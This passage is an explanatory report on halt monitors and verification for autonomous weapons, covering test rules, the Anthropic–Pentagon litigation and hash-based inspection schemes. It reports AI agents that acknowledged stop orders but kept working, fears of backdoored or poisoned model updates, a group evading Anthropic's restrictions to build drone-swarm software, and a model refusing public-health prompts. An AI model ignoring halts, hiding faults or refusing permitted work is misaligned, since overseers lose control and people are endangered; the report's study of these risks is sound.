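*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of such a monitor on a modified F-16 fighter. The monitor repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. If the turn would leave plenty of room, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the monitor blends in more of the turn, and it can take over completely at the limit. It works the same way whether a person or an AI program is flying.

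Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The monitor passed all 14 test points, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The aircraft's controls had responded in a more complex way than the monitor's mathematical model assumed, and the safety guarantee depends on that model. Even if the 14 test points had been independent trials, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate was below about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

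A monitor for the imaginary gun would also have to allow for the time the gun takes to stop firing. If the barrel is swinging towards the barracks at 60 degrees a second and the gun takes 0.2 seconds to stop firing, the monitor must cut the firing circuit 12 degrees before the forbidden sector begins.

Monitors that each check one vehicle or weapon can all report compliance while the group breaks a rule. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a simulated surveillance mission with four uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle's own monitor reported compliance, but a monitor that compared the vehicles found three violations, including combined radio emissions above the mission's limit. The base's two guns could have a similar problem. If both cameras failed at dusk, each gun's monitor would correctly halt its own gun, and the base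 would have no defence.

### When no action is safe

The F-16 monitor works because the aircraft has a safe action, turning away. Its designers had to assume conditions from which that turn would always keep the aircraft within its limits. A gun under attack may have no safe action. If a helicopter is in the line of fire and a drone is ten seconds from the barracks, firing may kill the helicopter's crew and holding fire may let the drone kill soldiers. The monitor can then only follow a priority that a commander has already chosen.

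A loitering munition can circle safely only until its battery runs low. If the nearest empty ground is four kilometres away and the munition flies at 40 metres a second, it needs at least 100 seconds of power to get there. The monitor must act before the battery drops below that level. Once the final dive is too steep to pull out of, the munition may have no safe action left.

Even when refusing an action is safe, it can stop a system from doing its job. Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated evacuations with a planning program that didn't include the rules for sharing casualty records. Without their monitor, the program delivered the record in every run but broke a rule in 77 per cent of them. With the monitor, it broke no rules but delivered the record in only 85 per cent of runs. In the other 60 runs, it couldn't reach a medical facility permitted to receive the record. Delaying 15 per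 cent of casualty records may be acceptable, but a gun that fails to fire in 15 per cent of attacks probably isn't.

### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a stop function that works only in tests without such countermeasures wouldn't meet the standard.

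The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It lists "cognitive electronic attack", roughly jamming that uses AI to adapt to its target, among the examples of what testing covers. Several of its other requirements bear on halts:

- Tests of how well the system withstands attack must include attempts to corrupt an AI model's data or to deceive the model.
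- Testers must keep some test data from the developers and include unfamiliar conditions in it, so that the developers can't tune the software to the test.
- Testers must combine live equipment with simulation to explore failures and damaged or degraded states safely.
- They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

Burak Oktenli, who proposed the slow restart rule, argues in his Modern War Institute article that these documents already require most of the necessary tests but don't explicitly require testers to record the permission state over time. Testers who logged only shots could miss a serious fault. If jamming wrongly restored the gun's permission to fire for two seconds while no drone was in range, the gun wouldn't shoot, and the testers would record a success.

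The directive also requires testers to check, with automated tools where feasible, that any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests has not degraded "critical safety features". They must also look for new operating states. The Pentagon's testing director can require separate tests of each new or revised state, and a change to the state transition matrix may require new tests of the whole system. If engineers gave the imaginary gun a sixth state for warning shots, the number of possible moves between states would rise from 20 to 30.

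Frequent software updates sent by radio make it harder to keep test records current, according to the Lieber Institute article on combat-drone software. Running 3,000 one-minute trials takes 50 hours, so a team that had to repeat them after a weekly update would do little else. Automated simulation would be faster, but it would again test the simulator instead of the gun.

Some systems also change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They found that the practices rely on assumptions including that a system behaves repeatably, has fixed connections to other systems and stays the same after testing. AI agents that choose their own sources and build up memories make those assumptions less reliable, so an agent may behave differently a week after its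 test.

This problem largely doesn't affect the imaginary gun's fixed halt logic, but it would affect an AI agent in the command post that sends the gun orders. Richard and colleagues recommend narrower claims, such as that the software can't exceed a particular limit, and conditions under which test evidence expires. They did not assess whether people can supervise these agents effectively, because that requires experiments with human operators.

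Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until testing procedures for them mature. The manual probably would not cover the AI agent in the command post, since most such agents run on language models, a form of generative AI. The department's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) also covers testing autonomous systems during development.

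### Do AI systems stop when told to?

Some of the clearest public measurements of how AI agents respond to a stop order come from civilian computer work. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had AI agents run a routine server check and ordered them to halt after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials. They acknowledged the order but carried on all 20 times it came as a message in the conversation, and never mentioned it when it appeared among the server's output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of its trials.

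Munirathinam then put a separate program around the agents that ended their work as soon as it detected the halt order. This stopped the agents in all 120 trials, across six models, while agents left to obey the order themselves stopped in 23 per cent of trials. These models are no longer current and none controlled a weapon, but the same design lesson applies to weapons. A halt should act on the firing circuit from outside the AI, and testers shouldn't count an agent's acknowledgement of the order as a stop.

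Military studies have mostly tested whether language models recommend lawful actions, which is a different skill from stopping. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Compliance with the law of war ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Three of the nine models also graded the answers against checklists written by military lawyers, and this overlap may have affected the scores.

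The result most relevant to retesting is that compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on smaller hardware, sharply reduced compliance. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4 cut its compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent. The other two small models also lost more than half of their compliance. A test of the uncompressed model would therefore be badly misleading about the compressed one, even though an engineer might regard compression as a routine step in installing software on a drone. Under Manual 5000.101, testers should consider the effect of compression.

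In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, and found what they call critical gaps. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses simulated sequences of decisions instead of single questions. A sequence is a closer test of stopping, because a model that refuses an unlawful order at the start may still fail to abandon a lawful attack when the facts change halfway through.

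*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which military operators write orders, including abort commands, in the words they would really use, and testers check whether the agent interpreted them as intended. This could have revealed that "cease fire" meant different things on the base's two guns.

A good test would also record what the system did before it stopped. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that studies of civilian agents measure either whether an agent stops or whether it acts outside its permitted scope, but never both. An agent could therefore get a perfect score for stopping even if it had done damage first. For the imaginary gun, testers should record whether it stopped after each command, how many rounds it fired before stopping and where they landed.

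## Who can change the halt settings after approval?

A test shows how a weapon behaved with the software, settings and connections it had that day. After a senior official approves the weapon, people keep changing all of these, usually for good reasons. Some changes disable a halt without changing the halt logic, because every halt condition depends on data from elsewhere.

### Four parties with access

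| Party | What it can change | Example at the imaginary base |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Program code, trained models, updates | Replaces the model that recognises drones |
| Integrator | Connections between systems, and which source or command takes priority | Links the gun to a new command post |
| Armed force | Mission files, boundaries, hours, thresholds | Enters the restriction on the north road |
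| Connected systems | Target lists, map data, friend-or-foe data | Send the gun the positions of friendly aircraft |

The developer can change the most, since it can rewrite the halt logic. The integrator is the company or military unit that connects the gun to radars, radios and a command post. Its engineers may never open the gun's program, but they decide which source supplies each input and which command takes priority when two conflict.

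The armed force changes only stored values, but changing one of them can matter as much as changing the code. At the gun's 95 per cent identity threshold, a wrong shot counts as 19 times as bad as letting a drone through. If an officer who expects a heavy attack lowers the threshold to 60 per cent, the officer may think of it as adjusting the gun's sensitivity, but a wrong shot then counts as only one and a half times as bad as letting a drone through.

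Commanders need some of this access. Nobody at the base could have extended the road restriction for the late convoy if only the manufacturer could edit it. A workable rule would let the crew make any halt condition stricter on the spot, but require approval from outside the unit to loosen one beyond the tested range. The crew could still raise the identity threshold to 99.9 per cent, though, and the gun might then no longer fire at anything.

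Data from connected systems, such as aircraft positions, must keep changing to be useful, so nobody can approve it in advance. An official can approve only its source, its format and what the gun does when the data is missing or makes no sense.

### A halt that never triggers

The gun's aircraft condition holds fire if a friendly aircraft is within 500 metres of the line of fire. Suppose the original receiver labels each helicopter "friendly aircraft", and the condition searches for that label. The base then connects the gun to a new command post, whose software labels the same helicopters "own aircraft". The condition no longer finds a match, and because data is still arriving normally, it comes out false rather than unknown. When a medical helicopter takes off 200 metres from the line of fire, the gun can fire.

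Nobody has changed the halt code or the 500-metre setting. The proof that the gun can't fire while a halt condition is true still holds, because the condition never becomes true. The fault could also stay hidden for some time. If helicopters spend 15 minutes a day near the line of fire and the gun fires four bursts a day at random times, a burst would first coincide with a helicopter after about 24 days on average. After three weeks without an incident, the crew could easily conclude that the new connection works.

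A change of units can weaken the halt. If the gun is set to hold fire when a helicopter comes within 500 metres, but the new command post reports distances in feet, the gun will hold fire only when the helicopter is within 500 feet, or about 150 metres.

The other three conditions can fail in similar ways.

| Halt condition | What changes | Why the halt doesn't trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Road | A new radio relay repeats the convoy leader's last message whenever the leader is silent | Yesterday's "road clear" counts as today's report |
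| Identity | The developer supplies a recognition model that gives higher scores | Birds that used to score 80 per cent now score 96, above the unchanged threshold |
| Permission | A scheduling program renews the commander's permission at every shift change | Eight hours never pass without a renewal |

In the last case, the records would contain a valid permission for every moment. But the eight-hour limit was meant to make a commander check the surroundings again, and the scheduling program can't detect that a market has opened in the field.

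Engineers can prevent some of these failures by making the gun stricter about the data it accepts. It could apply the default for missing data to any label it doesn't recognise, and reject any report that lacks a unit or a recent time. These checks catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated. American policy requires testers to check that changes haven't degraded critical safety features, but they can do this only if someone realises that a new label in another organisation's software counts as a change to the gun.

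### What the Pentagon feared from Anthropic

In 2026 American courts considered how much a supplier can change after delivery. The case concerned Claude, a general-purpose language model rather than a gun's control software. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. It is made by Anthropic, an American AI company, whose terms for military customers ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

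According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds.

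Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box with possible hidden biases or back doors. In a court declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

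The evidence for that prediction was weak. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, but Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop this use. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But requiring such a call would give a supplier control over the override. That might be tolerable for planning that takes days, but the operator of the imaginary gun has 25 seconds once a drone is in range.

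### What Anthropic replied

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in Washington, says that once Claude is running in the Pentagon's classified systems, the company has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it" and can't see how the military uses it. The company can influence Claude's behaviour only before deployment, and the government tests every model before putting it into use. The ban on autonomous warfare is a contract term that the company can't enforce by technical means.

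The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted this account. A deployed model is static, so engineers can't update it like ordinary software. They have to train a new model and replace the old one. The government's version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

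The government then changed its argument. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only model updates. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

So the public evidence gives little support to the fear of a remote shutdown during a battle. The concern about new versions is stronger, because whoever trains the next model decides how it behaves. Testing each version only partly addresses this, because a supplier could hide a fault by confining it to a situation too rare for trials to catch. But this risk applies to every company that supplies trained models, and the California judge noted that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

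A supplier's restriction can also get in the way when the supplier means no harm. In 2025 Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A refusal that comes from training acts like an unwritten halt condition, so a user may discover it only when the work stops.

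### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August 2026 the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems didn't cover a public disagreement over contract terms.

A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing national-security functions, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

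Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the opinion, reports that Anthropic denied having a "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that this broader law requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and deception and was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

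At the hearing in May, Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon would soon need a newer model because AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A weapon's owner must also decide whether to replace software that has already been tested. An owner who refuses every update keeps the version that testers examined, including its known faults. An update fixes some of those faults, but the old test results may no longer apply.

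The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The appeals court asked whether the supplier could change the product in a way that kept the Pentagon from using it, while the California court also asked whether there was any reason to expect sabotage.

The label under the broader law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United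 States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Launchers that couldn't fire long-range missiles

Governments also restrict the weapons they supply. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing American officials, that the United States had secretly modified the 20 HIMARS rocket launchers it had sent to Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles. HIMARS is a truck that carries either six guided rockets, with a range of about 80 kilometres, or one larger ATACMS missile, with a range of up to about 300 kilometres. The American government wanted to keep Ukraine from striking deep inside Russia, which it feared could lead to a wider war.

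HIMARS isn't autonomous, because its crew chooses each target, but the reported change shows a supplier building in a stop that the user didn't choose. The United States hadn't given Ukraine any ATACMS missiles then, so the modification would have mattered only if Ukraine had obtained some elsewhere.

The restriction suited its purpose poorly because it blocked a type of missile, although the worry was about where the missiles would land. A crew near the border could still have fired the shorter-range rockets into Russia. The restriction would also have prevented a long-range strike on an ammunition depot 150 kilometres behind the front in occupied Ukraine, even though such a strike wouldn't have raised the same worry. A limit based on the target's coordinates would have suited the purpose better, but it would have depended on stored data that somebody could change.

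The restriction did not remain a general one. In October 2023 Ukraine used American-supplied ATACMS missiles against airfields in occupied territory, so by then it had launchers that could fire them. The American government had changed its mind about the risk when it supplied the missiles, and keeping the limit it had wanted in 2022 would have obstructed its new policy.

If a supplier doesn't tell the crew about a limit like this, the crew may find out only when a launch fails, too late to plan around it.

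### A swarm with its own friendly list

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a small group of Russian freelancers who were using Claude to develop an autonomous swarm of attack drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes the project. The developers wrote and tested the software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They trained a vision program on captured battlefield footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", and put Russian systems on the friendly list. The targets included a "person" class. The onboard software could select a target and order the drone to detonate without human involvement.

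The Insider's account describes no halt condition. It mentions a small onboard language model that would control whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base. Observing or returning could amount to a halt, but the account doesn't say when a drone would have to do either. It also mentions a mission area covering several front-line cities and supply routes, but doesn't say that a drone would have to stop at the edge.

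The friendly list comes closest, because it would stop a drone from attacking whatever the software recognised as Russian. But it would protect Russian equipment, not civilians. A program that sorts targets only into friendly and enemy has no category for an ambulance, and a "person" class on its own doesn't distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who has surrendered. The list would also need constant revision, because the drones could classify a new Russian vehicle as an enemy if nobody had added it.

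At the imaginary base, some dangerous changes would take effect only if the developer, the integrator and the commander each made a mistake or missed one. In this case, a few freelancers wrote the software and apparently also chose the target classes and the friendly list. They said a Russian state research fund and the Defence Ministry were paying them, but Anthropic couldn't confirm this. A military customer, if there was one, might have had its own approval process, but the account describes none.

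A supplier of programming tools can do little about a finished weapon, as Anthropic's response shows. The company blocked the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. Those steps could slow the group's further work, but Claude Code had already saved its results in the project's files. The work had begun in mid-May, about four months before the report. The group also looked ordinary, since eight of its nine accounts did only civilian freelance jobs.

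The developers had used rented servers to get around Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude. The terms that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon restrained a customer who had signed a contract and was likely to observe it, but not people who were already evading the company's rules.

### Should a supplier be able to restrict a weapon?

A supplier often knows how its product fails better than the user does. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and said the proposed limits came from understanding the model's "edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. A restriction can also make a transfer possible. If the American government thought unmodified launchers too risky to send, Ukraine might otherwise have received fewer launchers or none. A built-in limit may also still apply if an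 enemy captures the weapon and tries to use it.

Hegseth objected that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the American military. The objection is serious because voters can hold an elected government accountable for how it fights, but not a company's executives. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but held that a company may decline to provide a product for uses it considers unsafe. That right is easier to defend when the customer can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which weakens the claim that the company's refusal amounted to a veto. A smaller country that depends on one supplier's launchers doesn't have that option.

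A restriction can also lead to deaths when conditions change faster than the manufacturer can update it. Suppose the manufacturer has limited the imaginary gun to drones with a wingspan under three metres, to protect light aircraft, and the enemy starts sending drones with a wingspan of four. The manufacturer needs three days to test and approve a new limit. If two large drones a day get through and each kills 0.2 people on average, they will kill an average of 1.2 people during the delay. But if the base removes the limit itself, the gun may shoot down a light aircraft with four people aboard. A manufacturer that takes three days and a commander who won't wait are both acting reasonably.

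The buyer's risk depends largely on whether the supplier fixes the limit before delivery or can still change it afterwards. A buyer who knows about a fixed limit can test it, plan around it or buy a different weapon. A live connection that lets the supplier stop the gun would help after a theft, but it adds another party whose mistakes or stolen credentials could disarm the base during an attack. The Pentagon's first argument against Anthropic was about a live connection of this kind, but the evidence in court pointed to limits the company set before delivery, in the contract and in the model's training.

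For the wingspan limit, the manufacturer could let the base commander lift the restriction at once, with a record sent to the manufacturer and the commander's superiors. This would cut the delay from days to minutes. But the arrangement relies on the commander's good faith, because it would not prevent a commander from deliberately shooting down a light aircraft.

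## How could anyone tell that the settings had been changed?

A record that a base commander lifted the manufacturer's wingspan limit is useful only if people who weren't there can trust it. The people who might want to check the gun differ greatly in their access to it, and they have different reasons for suspicion.

| Who checks | What they can examine | What they worry about |
|---|---|---|
| The force that owns the gun | The gun, its settings and logs, and its code if the contract allows | Mistakes, intruders and faulty updates |
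| An independent national reviewer, such as a testing office | Whatever the force hands over or the law lets the reviewer demand | A unit or programme office hiding a shortcut |
| Another state checking a treaty | The outside of the gun, plus whatever the treaty opens up | A government that cheats on purpose |

A force can rely on a lock if it holds the only key, but another state that suspects the force itself cannot rely on it.

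### Signed software

The developer signs each finished update by using a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature from the file. The gun stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone has altered the file since the developer signed it, the check fails and the gun keeps its old software. Phones and laptops check their updates this way.

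A valid signature shows who approved a file, but the file may still be faulty. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so unless the gun blocks lower version numbers, someone could reinstall last year's software and bring back a fault in the halt logic that has since been fixed. If the signature covers only the program, it also stays valid when a technician lowers the identity threshold from 95 to 60 per cent. The force would have to require signatures on settings too, perhaps from two people in different units for any change that makes a halt less strict.

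*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a US instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A reviewer could use that record to trace a bad change to its source. The approval rule wouldn't catch an officer who lowers a threshold by hand, because it applies to AI-generated changes.

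### One changed threshold

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the whole Book of Genesis to 64 characters. *AI Verification*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that inspectors hash a weapon's code after examining it and keep the result. If a later hash differs, the code has changed.

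A toy function illustrates the idea. It takes the gun's halt settings as five numbers and starts a running total at zero. For each number in turn, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the number and keeps only the last four digits.

| Setting | Approved value | Running total | Altered value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road sector, start (degrees) | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Road sector, end (degrees) | 10 | 860 | 10 | 860 |
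| Distance from friendly aircraft (metres) | 500 | 7160 | 500 | 7160 |
| Identity threshold (per cent) | 95 | 2055 | 60 | 2020 |
| Permission period (hours) | 8 | **3713** | 8 | **2628** |

The approved fingerprint is 3713 and the gun's is now 2628, so the checker can tell that something has changed, though not which setting.

The toy function is easy to defeat. Someone could lower the threshold to 60, raise the permission period to 1,093 hours (about 45 days), and still get 3713, with both halts loosened. CSET estimates that forging a match might take decades with the best real functions, although officially backed hash functions have turned out to have weaknesses before.

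Some settings, such as the hours of the road restriction, have to change daily. If the fingerprint covered them, each routine change would raise an alarm, and the crew would learn to ignore the alarms. A better fingerprint would cover the range within which the crew may set each value, and a log would record the values themselves.

### Hardware that reports what is running

If the gun's main program computes its own fingerprint, an altered program can still report 3713. Many ordinary computers have a separate security chip to prevent this. As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it, and the chip stores the results where later software can't erase them. A checker then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the stored hashes. The random number stops the computer from replaying a report from before the software was changed.

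Such a report covers what the computer loaded at start-up. If someone changes a threshold an hour later, the chip won't record the change unless the gun measures its settings again. CSET suggests a device that hashes a weapon's code from time to time and broadcasts the result, but calls it theoretical. It also suggests a sensor that learns the electromagnetic emissions of a weapon's processor and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. In research funded by the American military, a similar method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. However, jamming equipment, power lines and ageing circuits may also change the emissions.

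Another state has little reason to trust a chip that the gun's owner may have built or opened. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, faces the same problem in its work on checking AI data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concludes that reporting chips need better tamper-proofing. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards and controlled access rather than relying on seals or signing keys alone. Guards can protect a data centre, but they can't be used this way for guns in a war because no army will let foreign guards stand beside its weapons.

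### Logs that are hard to rewrite

Suppose an officer lowers the threshold to 60 at 10 a.m. and restores it at 4 p.m., and the fingerprint checks run at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Both checks would match, and only a log would have a record of the change.

The software makes a log tamper-evident by storing a hash of each entry in the next one. If someone deletes the ten o'clock entry, the hash stored in the following entry no longer matches the entry before it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the weapon also has to send its latest hash to somebody outside the unit. If it does this once a day, the unit can secretly rewrite at most a day of entries.

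Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. It also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. It doesn't prescribe specific mechanisms such as hashes or chips. According to CSET, anti-tamper methods deter and detect changes but can't rule them out. They also do little against an officer who has the password, and in that case the log matters most.

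### The same fingerprint, different data

When the new command post relabelled the base's helicopters, it disabled the gun's aircraft condition without changing any of the five settings, so the settings' fingerprint would still have been 3713. The hardware report, the log of settings and the signature on the gun's software would also have looked normal.

A reviewer could extend the fingerprint to cover the list of connected systems, their software versions and the format of their messages. CSET proposes a similar inspection, in which the inspector examines only the part of the weapon that releases fire and traces where its instructions come from. The purpose is to find out whether an AI could give the order to fire, but the same tracing would show that aircraft data now came from a new source.

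A fingerprint can't cover live aircraft positions, so the base has to test the gun's behaviour. If the command post sent a dummy helicopter signal every morning, the crew would notice within a day that the gun had stopped holding fire.

The directive partly addresses this problem. Before senior officials approve fielding an autonomous weapon, they must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in its "operational environment, data inputs, and use". But the imaginary gun is exempt from that review. It falls under a different monitoring rule, which covers changes to its design and operational environment but doesn't mention data inputs.

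Data can also become dangerous when nobody updates it. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was stale data in Maven, an AI targeting platform the Pentagon uses. Maven still classified the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than ten years. If that is right, the fingerprints of both the software and the site's record could have matched, and a useful check would have looked at the record's age.

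Identical software can also behave differently in new surroundings. The detectors that failed at dusk would have kept the same hashes all day. The directive addresses this by requiring a new senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. That works when the army moves a gun from the desert to a port, because someone has to order the move. But daylight fades without anyone giving an order, so the gun still needs its own brightness check.

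### A software switch

Another state would mainly want to know whether a person still decides on each attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for a group of scientists who want to ban these weapons, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann explained why this is hard to check. A semi-autonomous weapon may already find, track and rank targets by itself and wait only for a "go" signal, so converting it to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

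Sailors can already switch the Phalanx between manual and automatic modes. Tan reports that some weapons are capable of full autonomy, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One example is the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack.

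Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expected armed forces to reject the search as too intrusive. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that the owner could upload a different version soon after a clean inspection. Their alternative is to check attacks afterwards, using sealed records:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
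2. A device beside it stores a hash of this recording and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the control station's hash by radio, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, but the state keeps the recordings.
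5. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, either at random or because of a suspicion, and asks for the recordings. If a recording still produces the stored hash, nobody has altered it.

The command must come before the shot. A munition that destroys itself would send its data back before the attack.

A matching hash shows that a recording hasn't changed since the glass box sealed it, but the scene could have been staged. For example, a government could film an operator pressing a button that does nothing while software chooses the targets. It could also attack with a weapon that has no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and Altmann writes that cheating still needs systematic study.

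The scheme also leaves out halt settings. Engineers could add them by sealing the fingerprint of the code and settings into each record, along with the value of every halt condition at the moment of firing. Inspectors could then see that the threshold was 60 when the gun fired. But the imaginary gun is an automatic close-in defence. Altmann would exempt these weapons from a ban, and he hasn't yet worked out how to include them in the scheme.

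### Checks that come after the attack

A check made months after an attack is valuable as a deterrent, since it comes too late to save anyone the attack killed. If inspectors examine a random 2 per cent of attacks and a state makes ten illegal autonomous ones, they have an 18 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If the state makes 100, the chance is 87 per cent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose a policy of illegal attacks than an isolated violation, provided the recordings haven't been falsified.

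Gubrud and Altmann also argued that a powerful autonomous weapon needs so much testing that a government would struggle to hide the programme. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because Russian freelancers have written and tested swarm software with an AI coding tool.

Investigators can gather evidence from the battlefield without the owner's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and swarms too large for operators to control, and examining crashed drones. The lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a drone acted alone. Kallenborn also considers a missing AI chip strong evidence that it didn't, but CSET warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone to act alone. Encryption and self-destruct charges can defeat the examination, and wreckage is unlikely to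 reveal what the halt settings were.

### Secrecy

Governments have a good reason to refuse inspections. Openness that would reassure a rival might also reveal weaknesses in a country's own forces (CNAS, 2022). For example, an enemy who learned that the gun ignores anything below 95 per cent confidence could design drones to score just below that threshold.

Hashes are the main answer to concerns about secrecy, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file. Gubrud and Altmann write that someone who stole the treaty organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of long video recordings, but a short list of settings is easier to guess. If there are 100 possible thresholds, 24 permission periods and 1,000 aircraft distances, a rival can hash all 2.4 million combinations on a laptop to find the match. The owner can prevent this by adding a long secret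 random number to the list before hashing it, and revealing the number only if inspectors later ask for the settings.

Another state can also learn very little from a hash alone. A matching hash can show that the software is the same as last year's, but if the inspectors never examined last year's software, it may already have been autonomous.

### A register of approved systems

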